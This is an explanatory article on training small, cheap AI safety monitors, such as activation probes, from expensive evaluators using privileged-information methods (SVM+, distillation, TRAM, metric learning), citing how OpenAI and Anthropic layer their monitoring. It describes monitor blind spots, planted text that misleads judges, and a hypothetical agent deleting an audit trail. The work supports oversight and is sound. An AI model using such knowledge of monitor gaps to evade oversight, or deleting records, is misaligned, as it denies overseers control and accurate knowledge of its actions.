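# Training cheap safety monitors from expensive evaluators with privileged information

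## What can a cheap safety monitor learn from an expensive evaluator?

A safety monitor is a program that checks the work of another AI system and flags exchanges that may be harmful, such as a user's request for help with a cyberattack or an AI agent's attempt to enter a server without permission. Companies that run large language models want to monitor everything those models do, but careful judgements are slow and costly. They come from an *expensive evaluator*, which can be a human expert who reads the conversation closely, a second large language model prompted to act as a judge, or an investigation with tools that can establish what an agent did. A *cheap monitor* is a small, fast model that scores every exchange while the system is in use. Developers can build one by training the small model to reproduce an expensive evaluator's verdicts on a sample of exchanges. The evaluator is then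 called the *teacher* and the small model the *student*.

The reason to train a cheap monitor is to save money. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the system. Long conversations raise the cost further. If a judge rereads the whole conversation after each new message, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the number of messages, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). Forty messages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) make a conversation of 20,000 tokens, but the judge would read 410,000. Engineers can reduce this repeated work by storing the computation for text the judge has already processed.

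Published figures show roughly how much compute developers have used for safety monitoring. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, language models fine-tuned to block dangerous requests and replies, increased compute by about 23%. A more robust version, which reads each reply together with its prompt, used 50% more compute than the first. Better engineering and a lightweight screen over all traffic then cut that version's compute use more than fortyfold. Anthropic estimates, as cited in *Exstill* (2026), that the resulting system uses roughly 1% of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring training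 runs and evaluations adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

A developer can choose to spend a lot of compute on monitoring. OpenAI, for example, extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost" (*Safety overview*, 2026). But the part of such a system that runs on everything is normally the part that uses the least compute. OpenAI's monitoring starts with small classifiers that run at every token the model produces, and only what they flag, plus a small random sample, goes on to more compute-intensive review. For its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, however, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends the activity straight to a reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

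The same model can be a student in one arrangement and the expensive evaluator in another. OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner, an internal model that applies written policies to content, by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements. In biology and self-harm, the Safety Reasoner is itself the more expensive reviewer that backs up smaller classifiers.

### Training with information that will be missing later

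The theory of this kind of training comes from statistics and predates language-model judges. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, start from ordinary supervised learning, where the learner receives pairs (x, y). Here x describes an example and y is its correct class. The task is to pick, from some stock of candidate rules, the function f(x) that will misclassify new cases least often. In their own setting the learner receives triplets instead:

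(x₁, x₁*, y₁), (x₂, x₂*, y₂), …, (xₙ, xₙ*, yₙ)

The new element x* is additional information about the same example, which a teacher supplies during training. The learner must still produce a rule f(x) that works from x alone, because nobody will supply x* once the rule is in use, which is why Vapnik and Izmailov call x* *privileged information*.

Their main example is a hospital that wants a program to classify biopsy images as cancer or not cancer, quickly enough to guide a surgeon during an operation. Consulting a pathologist during surgery takes too long, so the program will have only the image. For past biopsies, though, the hospital also has the pathologist's written reports, with phrases such as "aggressive proliferation of cells of type A among cells of type B", and these can go into the training set. Each image is an x, each report an x*, and each diagnosis a y. The finished program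 returns a diagnosis from the image alone.

A diagnosis provides only one bit per image, while a report describes what mattered in the image. The report also uses a vocabulary meant for tumours, whereas pixels can represent anything from a tumour to a face. Vapnik and Izmailov argue that a student with access to such reports may need far fewer examples to find a good rule.

Safety monitoring fits the same scheme. The ordinary features x are whatever the cheap monitor can practically use on every exchange. They may be the text itself, an *embedding* (a list of numbers into which a small model condenses the text), or the *activations* of the monitored model (the internal numbers it computes while processing the conversation). A small classifier that reads activations is called an *activation probe*. Its advantage is that the monitored model has already computed its input. Kramár and colleagues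 estimate that their probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than the language-model classifiers they compared them with. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a developer may want many probes at once, for many kinds of harm, which makes low cost more important.

Privileged information is what a judge or an investigator had when the training labels were made: the judge's written reasoning, the full text of the safety policy, the results of tool calls, and records of what happened later. A developer can save all of this for a training set of several thousand exchanges. Producing it for every exchange in production would mean running the expensive evaluator on all of them.

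### Three advantages an evaluator may have

The items in that list need separate treatment because an evaluator can be better than a monitor for different reasons. It may do more computation on the same input, have more input, or know what happened afterwards.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system in which some evaluators have more computation and others also have more information. A model-based reviewer follows the activation probes. It works with the same context that the agent had when it acted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the system. Its advantage over a small text classifier reading that context would therefore be the extra computation of a larger model with room to reason. The investigative agent at the next layer also has more input, because it can read the agent's whole history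 and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with other telemetry and with network logs, which no amount of reasoning about the transcript could reproduce.

If someone with only the ordinary features x, but unlimited time and skill, could work out everything relevant in x*, then x* is the product of extra computation; otherwise it contains outside information. Formally, x* adds information when P(y | x, x*), the probability of the label given both, differs from P(y | x), the probability given x alone.

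By this test, the pathologist's report is not privileged information in the strict sense, though it would be if the pathologist had also drawn on the patient's chart. Vapnik and Izmailov note that a rule built on the reports cannot beat the best possible rule built on the pixels, since all the information originates in the image. Their own definition is wider and includes anything the teacher supplies only in training. Similarly, when a language-model judge reasons at length over the same transcript, its reasoning can greatly help a student but contains no evidence about the case that was not already in the transcript.

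How good the student can become depends on whether the evaluator's advantage is more computation or more input. If it is computation, the student could in principle copy the evaluator perfectly, and is limited only by its small size and the number of training examples. Using activations eases the first limit, because a probe on them builds on computation that a very large model has already done. If the evaluator had more input, the missing information limits the student's accuracy however it is trained. Suppose ten transcripts are identical in every feature the monitor can use, but in three of them the agent deleted an audit trail, which only the server logs record. An investigator with the logs can identify those three, while the monitor can do no better than score all ten 0.3. Training with the logs as privileged information may help the monitor learn that score from fewer examples, but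 it won't enable the monitor to distinguish the three transcripts from the other seven.

More input also has drawbacks. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which deals with judges that approve or block hacking agents' actions before they run, notes that every additional token makes a verdict more expensive. It describes its expectation that more context improves accuracy as naive. The added material also gives an attacker somewhere to plant text that misleads the judge.

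A reasoning judge reads the safety policy with each exchange, while a conventional classifier, in OpenAI's description, never receives it and has to infer the rules from examples that people labelled under them. Because the policy is the same for every training example, it cannot account for differences between labels, and the classifier can in principle learn it from them. This is consistent with OpenAI's experience that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason directly from the policy text. The classifier is at a disadvantage when the policy changes, because it has to be retrained, while the judge only needs the new text.

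Knowledge of what happened afterwards is the clearest case of privileged information, and the other two examples in Vapnik and Izmailov's paper are both of this kind. One is a rule that predicts the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand, trained on old records that also describe complications during the operation and symptoms in the following weeks. The other predicts whether an exchange rate will rise, and its training data include the rates after the moment of prediction. A developer can pay to obtain missing input, such as the server logs for a suspicious exchange, but cannot obtain knowledge of later events when the decision is made.

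A version of this arises whenever a monitor must act while the model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless as a whole, but in use a probe must score every token based only on the text so far. The label therefore reflects later text that the probe cannot see, which can mislead the probe as well as teach it. If a reply opens with two paragraphs of ordinary chemistry and turns dangerous in the third, a naive training procedure would penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training objective to give more weight to the tokens most relevant to the verdict, so the probe could confidently score a beginning as harmless even if the exchange later became harmful. They found this change crucial to the probes' performance.

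### How to measure what the monitor has learned

A few measures recur throughout this field, and all but one compare a monitor's verdicts or scores with the truth. In an invented sample of 1,000 exchanges, 50 of them harmful, the *base rate* (the share of harmful cases) is 5%, far higher than in real traffic.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
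| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, also called the false-negative rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges flagged by mistake, 19 of 950, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, 40 of 59, or about 68%. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, and it falls steeply when harm is rare. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time, compared with 97.1% for this one.

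Recall and the false-positive rate have to be reported together, because a developer can raise recall by flagging more or lower the false-positive rate by flagging less. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors of misbehaviour, therefore lists miss rates (one minus recall) and false-positive rates separately. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, ranked poorly on miss rate but had relatively few false positives. GPT-5-Mini missed less but had a moderately higher false-positive rate.

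Recall is also hard to measure outside a test set, because nobody knows about the ten harmful exchanges that got through. One remedy is to send the expensive evaluator some of the traffic that the monitor passed. OpenAI does this with a random 5% of what its probes don't flag because, Diario TI reports, it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

Most monitors give a score, and someone then chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scores without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. More computation can raise AUROC even when the input stays the same. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*,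 one monitor that worked through agents' transcripts step by step, looking for injected instructions, scored 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter one. On another of the benchmark's tasks, the two step-by-step monitors both scored 0.90 or above with the small model.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 30% of the exchanges it scores at 0.3 are harmful. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of a well-calibrated monitor's scores by ten would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

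*Fidelity* is how closely the student's judgements match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is correct. A student can match the teacher and be wrong, or differ from it and be right. Suppose the teacher raises no false alarms but misses ten of the 50 harmful exchanges in the sample. A student that copies the teacher exactly has perfect fidelity and a recall of 80%. A student that catches five of those ten and agrees with the teacher everywhere else has lower fidelity but a recall of 90%. A tester who has only the teacher's labels will count those five catches as false positives, and the recall they calculate will measure fidelity rather than correctness.

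Two classifiers can also perform equally well without agreeing on individual cases. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, along with the probe they selected for further study, on short attack prompts labelled by cybersecurity experts. Each missed 8.58% of the prompts, but this does not mean that both missed the same ones. On harmless security questions that resemble attacks, the judge flagged 14.09% and the probe 6.71%. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to the judge, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone, which suggests that their mistakes differed, though the error bars are wide.

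## How does information available only in training help a student learn?

The theory of how privileged information saves training examples starts from a gap between two error bounds.

Both bounds come from VC theory, which Vapnik developed with Alexey Chervonenkis. They limit how badly a rule chosen on the basis of n training examples can do on new cases. Much depends on whether the classes are *separable*, meaning that some rule in the available set sorts every training example correctly. The flexibility of the set matters too. VC theory measures it by the *VC dimension* h, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way (for straight lines in a plane, h is 3). With probability 1 − η, the bounds are:

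separable: error on new cases < O*((h − ln η) / n)

not separable: error on new cases < error on the training set + O*(√((h − ln η) / n))

O* gives the order of magnitude, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With n training examples, the uncertainty shrinks as 1/n when the classes are separable and only as 1/√n when they are not. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference with 320 examples in the separable case against 100,000 in the other, since the square root of 100,000 is about 316. These worst-case guarantees omit constants, so the comparison shows the scale of the gap but doesn't predict how many labels a developer would save.

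A student trained on safety labels often learns at the slow rate because reviewers disagree and make mistakes. Exchanges with identical features can also have different labels, as with the ten transcripts and the deleted audit trail.

### Slack variables and the oracle teacher

Vapnik and Izmailov look for the cause of the gap in the *support vector machine* (SVM), a method that separates two classes with a flat boundary. It turns each x into a vector z, often with very many coordinates, and scores it as w·z + b. Positive scores mean harmful (y = +1) and negative scores mean harmless (y = −1). If the classes are separable, the SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin by minimizing w·w subject to

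yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

If they are not, no w and b can satisfy all these constraints. The SVM then relaxes them and minimizes

w·w + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The *slack variable* ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the required margin, and C is the weight of the penalty on slack. An example with zero slack is safely on the correct side of the boundary. One with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but too near the boundary, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. For instance, an exchange labelled harmful with a score of −0.5 has a slack of 1.5.

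The SVM must estimate the slacks along with the boundary. If z has N coordinates, it has to find N + n numbers from n examples, and each new example brings another unknown. Vapnik and Izmailov guess (their own word) that this explains the slow rate. To test the idea they imagine an oracle teacher who supplies, for every training example, the slack ξᵢ⁰ that it has under the best rule in the set. The student now minimizes w·w subject to

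yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰,

where the right-hand side is a known number, and only the boundary is left to estimate. For this *oracle SVM* the 1/n rate returns. The hard cases remain unpredictable, because the bound on the student's error still includes the error rate of the best rule. But the student approaches that rate much faster, because it no longer has to work out from the data which examples even a good rule would get wrong.

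No real teacher can supply these numbers, since calculating them would require the best rule. A reviewer can, however, describe an exchange in terms that indicate how hard it is to classify. Vapnik and Izmailov therefore have the teacher supply x*, and the student learns a *slack function* that estimates the slack from x*. The student picks this function from a limited set with its own VC dimension, h*. Their guarantee for this arrangement is

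error on new cases ≤ P(the slack function permits an error) + O*((h + h* − ln η) / n).

The last term shrinks at the fast rate, but the probability before it must also fall to its best achievable value, and VC theory ordinarily guarantees only the slow rate, √(h*/n), for that. The student learns faster overall only if the teacher's descriptions and the set of slack functions suit each other unusually well. Vapnik and Izmailov also guess that a really intelligent teacher can arrange this. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that the justification also doesn't extend beyond SVMs, so it gives no assurance about a monitor built from a neural network.

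### Similarity control

The method that puts the slack function to work is *SVM+*, which Vapnik introduced in 2006. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, give it in a compact form. Let z* be the vector for the privileged description x*. SVM+ minimizes

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ = w*·zᵢ* + b*,

subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

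The student estimates w* and b* instead of n separate slacks. If the reviewers' notes record which requests were framed as fiction, and such requests tend to be hard to classify, a single coefficient can raise the slack for all of them. The constant γ controls how complex the slack function can be. Vapnik and Izmailov's 2015 version also lets the slack depend on the label and allows each example a small individual correction, which the training objective penalizes.

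An equivalent version of the problem, its *dual*, shows what the teacher changes. The dual has one unknown αᵢ per training example, which is that example's influence on the finished rule. It also uses a *kernel*, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ, which measures how alike two examples are in the ordinary features, and a second kernel K* that does the same for their privileged descriptions. SVM+ maximizes

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/2γ) Σ dᵢdⱼ K*(xᵢ*, xⱼ*)

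subject to Σ yᵢαᵢ = 0, Σ dᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C + dᵢ.

In an ordinary SVM every dᵢ is zero, so no example's influence may exceed C. SVM+ can raise this cap for some examples if it lowers it for others. When it moves an amount t of the cap from one example to another, the term with K* imposes a penalty of t²/2γ times the squared distance between their privileged descriptions. The penalty is therefore close to zero for two exchanges with nearly identical reviewer's notes, even if their embeddings are far apart, and large for exchanges whose notes differ greatly.

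This is what Vapnik and Izmailov mean by *similarity control*. An ordinary SVM sees the training inputs only through the table of similarities K, and the teacher adds a second table, K*, to correct it. The correction works only during training, however. The finished rule is

f(x) = Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b,

which does not contain K*. It still compares a new exchange with the old ones by the cheap features alone, and the teacher has changed only how much each old one counts. Methods that learn a distance, by contrast, change the comparison itself.

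Solving for both sets of unknowns together is slow on large training sets. As a shortcut, Vapnik and Izmailov suggest first training an ordinary SVM on the privileged descriptions, then scaling its slacks to estimate the student's. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) proposes Margin Transfer, which needs only standard SVM software and performed about as well as SVM+ in recognizing objects in images. The paper's analysis of both methods suggests that privileged information can measure how hard each example is.

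Lapin, Hein and Schiele prove a result that makes this reading precise. They compare SVM+ with a *weighted SVM*, which has no privileged information but charges a separate price cᵢ for each example's slack:

minimize ½‖w‖² + Σ cᵢξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

With the right weights, a weighted SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution, apart from the offset b, which the weighted SVM doesn't always determine uniquely. These weights are the caps in the SVM+ dual, cᵢ = C + dᵢ. The reviewers' notes therefore affect the SVM+ solution only through one number per training example, however detailed the notes are.

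Lapin, Hein and Schiele use three points on a line to show that SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. The points at 1, 2 and 3 are labelled positive, negative and positive, with weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM finds the rule f(x) = 3 − 2x, which misclassifies the point at 3 with a loss of 4 and has no loss on the others. The weighted average loss is 2/3, and the plain average is 4/3. In any SVM+ solution, the weighted average is at least as large as the plain average, so no choice of privileged features, C or γ will make SVM+ return this rule.

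SVM+ tends to put extra weight on hard examples, even though the method began with an oracle excusing them. Hard examples are informative because a student who knows an example's slack knows where the boundary should lie relative to it. The restriction on its weights is awkward for a developer who knows that certain labels are wrong and wants the student to ignore them. A weighted SVM can give those examples zero weight, but SVM+ may have no equivalent solution. The restriction matters less when many examples lie well clear of the margin, because their weights can fall without moving the boundary. Lapin, Hein and Schiele do not conclude that weighting is better. Someone has to choose the n weights, and a developer with privileged descriptions can use SVM+ to do so.

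### Knowledge transfer

The student learns from slacks which cases are hard, but not what the teacher looked for in them. Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, *knowledge transfer*, is meant to pass on the parts of the teacher's rule. It has four steps.

1. Train a rule on the privileged descriptions and the labels, the pairs (xᵢ*, yᵢ). For an SVM it is a weighted sum of similarities to the training descriptions.
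2. Approximate this rule with a small number m of component functions: f*(x*) ≈ Σ βₖK*(uₖ, x*) + b*. Each uₖ is a reference point in the privileged space, and each component measures how closely a description resembles it.
3. For each component, fit a regression φₖ(x) that predicts its value from the ordinary features. The training pairs are (xᵢ, K*(uₖ, xᵢ*)).
4. Recombine the predictions into a rule that needs only x: f(x) = Σ βₖφₖ(x) + b*. If the regressions are imprecise, estimate new coefficients from the labels, or run SVM+ with the predicted components as its ordinary features.

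Vapnik and Izmailov call the reference points "fundamental elements of knowledge" and the component functions "frames". Finding the smallest adequate set of reference points is computationally difficult in general, but there is an exact solution for the quadratic kernel, K*(u, v) = (u·v)², where the reference points are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the training descriptions. In earlier experiments on handwritten digits, this matched the original SVM's accuracy with at most a twentieth as many elements.

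The components can also be the privileged features themselves. Suppose an expensive judge records, for each training exchange, whether the user claims to be authorized, whether the reply contains working code, and whether it names a target. The developer trains one small model to predict each answer from the cheap features, and the monitor bases its verdict on the predictions. *Detection under Privileged Information* (2016) gives an algorithm for this. For each privileged feature, the algorithm selects the ordinary features that predict it best and fits a mapping function, which estimates the privileged feature when the detector is in use. The quality of these estimates depends on how large and complete the training data are, so the paper advises measuring their quality before relying on them.

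The predicted features are functions of x, so they contain no new evidence. Vapnik and Izmailov expect a benefit because each component of the teacher's rule should be simpler to learn than the whole rule. They expect no benefit from a linear kernel, where the whole rule is a single component and predicting it from x would generally be as hard as the original problem. They measure what a teacher can offer by dividing the VC dimension needed for the ordinary features by the VC dimension needed for the teacher's specialized descriptions.

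This can help only if the rule learned from x* is more accurate than the one learned from x. That is possible even when x* is derived from x. Vapnik and Izmailov remark that, in this case, a rule in the privileged space cannot beat the best possible rule in the ordinary one, but rules learned from limited data fall short of the best possible. With a few hundred examples, a student may find a nearly perfect rule over a reviewer's dozen categories but only a poor one over 1,000 embedding coordinates. As the number of examples grows, a student trained only on x catches up.

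The remark does not apply if x* contains outside information, as it did in the paper's one experiment with knowledge transfer. The task was to detect targets in aerial video. A wide-angle, low-resolution camera supplied 15 ordinary features, and a narrow-angle, high-resolution camera, available only in training, supplied 116 privileged ones. The student used the 15 ordinary features plus predictions of all 116 privileged ones. With 192 training examples, the largest number tried, it closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM with only the ordinary features and one with the privileged features. It still made twice as many errors as the SVM with the privileged features.

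The gain in this experiment grew as the training set increased from 64 to 192 examples, although a student with more data should need its teacher less. The regressions also need data, and with very few examples they may be too poor to be useful. When x doesn't determine x*, even more data can't make them exact, because each regression approaches the average value of its component among cases with the same x.

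### Generalized distillation

The most direct form of knowledge transfer trains the student to predict the teacher's whole description, x*, from the ordinary input. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) objects that this can be harder than the task itself. Writing a pathologist's report from an image, for example, is probably more complicated than telling whether the image shows cancer. In the paper's own method, *generalized distillation*, the student learns only from the probabilities that a teacher model derives from x* and doesn't try to reconstruct x*.

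The developer first trains the teacher function fₜ on the privileged descriptions, by minimizing the average of

ℓ(yᵢ, σ(fₜ(xᵢ*)))

plus a penalty on complexity. Here σ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and ℓ is the *cross-entropy*, a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The trained teacher then gives every training example a *soft label*,

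sᵢ = σ(fₜ(xᵢ*) / T),

and the student function fₛ learns from the ordinary features by minimizing the average of

(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ))).

The *temperature* T controls how soft the labels are. Suppose the teacher's score for "harmful" exceeds its score for "harmless" by 4 on one exchange and by 8 on another. At T = 1, the soft labels are 0.98 and 0.9997, which a student can hardly tell apart. At T = 4, they are 0.73 and 0.88, which clearly show the difference in the teacher's confidence.

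The *imitation weight* λ ranges from 0, where the student trains only on the original labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's predictions. Values in between are equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two. If a reviewer labelled an exchange harmful but the teacher puts the probability of harm at 0.3, a student with λ = 0.5 trains on a target of 0.65 instead of 1, which reduces the influence of a suspect label.

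Unlike SVM+, generalized distillation works with any learning algorithm, and the developer can choose the student's size. Ordinary distillation is the special case where x* is the same as x and the teacher is much more flexible than the student, as when a large judge and a small classifier read the same transcript. In Vapnik's case, the teacher is the simpler model, because a simple rule is enough when the description is rich.

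Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the student's learning into two stages. They assume that the teacher learns the truth at the fast rate, 1/n, thanks to its better features, and that the student learns to match the teacher at a rate of 1/nᵃ, with a between ½ and 1. Writing Fₛ and Fₜ for the flexibility of student and teacher, the student's excess error is then at most

O((Fₛ + Fₜ) / nᵃ) + εₗ + εₜ with a teacher, and O(Fₛ / √n) + εₛ without one.

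The ε terms are errors that remain even with unlimited data. εₗ is the student's error in matching the teacher, εₜ is the teacher's error in matching the truth, and εₛ is the error of a student matching the truth on its own. So a teacher helps if it is simple and accurate, the student can copy it well, and a is above ½.

This last condition is an assumption. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe it holds generally, because a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Provodin and colleagues call it strong and hard to satisfy in general. If a is only ½, the bound with a teacher shrinks no faster than the bound without one. A judge that returns only "flag" or "pass" gives the student no graded probabilities to learn from.

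Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems, each with 50 ordinary features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The table shows the percentage of test examples each model classified correctly.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student alone | Student with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distance of each example from the boundary, while the labels contained errors | 96 | 88 | 95 |
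| Noise-free versions of the student's features | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| Only the three features that mattered | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Only the three features that mattered, a different three for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

Distillation helped greatly when the teacher's knowledge was a simple function of the student's input, x. The true distance from the boundary is a single linear function of x, so the seven-point gain suggests that Vapnik and Izmailov are too pessimistic about rules with one component. A noise-free value for that component can correct the labels and give the student each case's distance from the boundary.

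When the teacher had noise-free features, it had information the student lacked, but the student's small gain was not statistically significant. The student could gain little because the noisy features in this set-up contain as much noise as signal. A short calculation shows that the best possible rule over them is right 75% of the time, so no student could have come near the teacher's 90%.

When the relevant features changed from one example to the next, the student had all the information it needed but could not use it, because a linear rule gives each feature a fixed weight and no fixed weights suit this problem. A monitor has the same difficulty if a phrase's meaning depends on context that its simple rule cannot take into account.

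The gains in the table come from very small training sets. When Provodin and colleagues repeated the test that had errors in the labels, the accuracy of the student trained without a teacher rose from 87% with 200 examples to 95% with 2,000, and distillation no longer had an advantage. This agrees with the theory, in which a teacher reduces the number of examples a student needs but doesn't raise the best accuracy it can reach.

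A teacher can also label examples that no human has labelled. In a test on small colour photographs, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a teacher on 300 clean labelled images and used it to produce soft labels for all 50,000 training images. These labels substantially improved a student given only noisy versions of the images. Distilling only the 300 labelled images brought no improvement. The same approach suits a developer with few expert verdicts and plenty of unlabelled traffic, though the gain may come more from the extra examples than from the privileged information.

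### Sharing a representation

In the methods so far, x* contains information about the exchange, but it can also describe how the label was produced. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) considers a case where x* includes the annotator's identity and one annotator lazily labels at random. A student that sees only x must treat these random labels as facts about the examples, while a model that also sees who supplied each label can learn to disregard that annotator.

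The difficulty is what to do in use, when there is no annotator. Probability theory offers an answer, which is to average over all the values that x* might have had:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, x*) p(x* | x) dx*

Averaging over the possible values of x* is called *marginalization*. Doing this directly requires a model of how x* depends on x, and a monitor would have to evaluate many values of x* for every exchange. Collier and colleagues therefore train a network to approximate the average in one step. The network in their method, *TRAM* (for "transfer and marginalize"), has a shared body φ(x), which turns the input into a representation, and two output layers, or heads. The privileged head receives φ(x) and x*, while the ordinary head receives only φ(x).

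Both heads learn to predict the label, but only the privileged head's errors change the shared body. The ordinary head learns to predict from the resulting representation. After training, the developer discards the privileged head, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than one that never had privileged information. The usual cross-entropy loss trains the ordinary head to approximate p(y | x), which is the average, for a given x, of the predictions that also use x*. Of all the predictions that depend on x alone, p(y | x) is the closest on average to those privileged predictions.

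Collier and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on artificial data. They generated 2,500 points along a sine curve and replaced about 30% of the values with random ones. The privileged information was an indicator of which values were random. A simple output layer fitted to a representation learned with the indicator matched the ideal curve almost perfectly, while one fitted to a representation learned without it did much worse. In a classification version, the output layer agreed with an ideal classifier on 96.7% of cases when the representation was learned with the indicator and 91.0% when it was learned without it.

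In this experiment, about three values in ten are random, with an average of zero, so the ideal curve is a sine wave at about 70% of the original's height. TRAM keeps label noise from degrading the representation, but its output still predicts the average label, noise included. If careless reviewers pass a fifth of the harmful exchanges they see, a monitor trained with TRAM will tend to score harmful exchanges too low.

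TRAM's gains on real data were modest. It raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1% on photographs labelled by crowd workers, where x* was the worker's identity, speed and experience. The test closest to safety monitoring used 405,130 comments from news websites with seven labels for toxicity. Here x* recorded which of 24 attributes, such as religion or gender, people had identified in each comment, and accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.2%. In both tests, a network that received the average x* when in use was as accurate as TRAM. Provodin and colleagues attribute TRAM's improvements to its architecture rather than to the privileged information.

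TRAM's theoretical support is narrow. Collier and colleagues prove a benefit for linear regression when the privileged features account for much of the variation in y, or when a substantial part of their average contribution cannot be expressed through the ordinary features. The proof assumes that the average value of x* for each x is known. Provodin and colleagues review an earlier analysis of marginalization that obtains the fast 1/n rate for a class of image networks, but only by assuming, without verification, that the model's variance can be made arbitrarily small.

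Collier and colleagues also found that TRAM needs a network large enough to overfit the noisy labels. Its benefit shrank with smaller networks, which have less capacity to memorize wrong labels. This limits TRAM's use for the monitors that use the least compute. An activation probe normally takes the monitored model's activations as they are, so it has no shared body for the privileged head to improve. With the representation fixed, TRAM's ordinary head would learn the same thing as it would without privileged information.

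## How can cheap features imitate an expensive evaluator's sense of similarity?

A monitor can learn from an expensive evaluator which exchanges are alike, as well as which are harmful. SVM+ uses these comparisons only during training, and the trained monitor still compares exchanges by their original cheap features. *Metric learning* instead fits a new distance over the cheap features, which the monitor keeps using after training.

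Suppose a monitor has only two cheap features. The first, topic, is 1 if the exchange concerns explosives and 0 if it concerns gardening. The second, operational detail, is 1 if the reply gives step-by-step instructions and 0 if it doesn't. Take three exchanges:

- A = (1, 0), a chat about the history of dynamite
- B = (1, 1), instructions for making a bomb
- C = (0, 0), a chat about the history of garden design

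A is equally close to B and C in raw distance, since it differs from each by 1 in a single feature. An evaluator who has read all three puts A and B at a distance of 3, and A and C at 0.5, because instructions matter far more to safety than the subject of a history lesson. The student needs a distance over the two features that matches the evaluator's.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Classical metric learning usually picks from one family, the *Mahalanobis distances*:

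d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

M is a symmetric table of weights with one row and one column per feature. It must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning the quantity under the root is never negative. The formula gives ordinary straight-line distance when M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A larger diagonal entry gives more weight to differences in that feature, and the other entries adjust for differences that occur in two features together.

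In the example, M = diag(0.25, 9) reproduces both of the evaluator's judgements. A and B differ only in operational detail, so their distance is √9 = 3, while A and C differ only in topic, so their distance is √0.25 = 0.5. Multiplying topic by 0.5 and operational detail by 3, then measuring ordinary distance, gives the same results. In general, M can be written as UUᵀ, and the Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance between Uᵀx and Uᵀx′, so learning the metric is equivalent to learning a linear mapping of the features.

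The two judgements fix only the diagonal of M. With zeros off the diagonal, B and C are 3.04 apart. If the evaluator judges them to be 3.2 apart, an off-diagonal entry of 0.495 matches that too. The entry can be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 without breaking the condition on M, which allows any distance between B and C from 2.5 to 3.5. The triangle inequality allows the same range, so a Mahalanobis distance can match any consistent set of judgements about these three exchanges.

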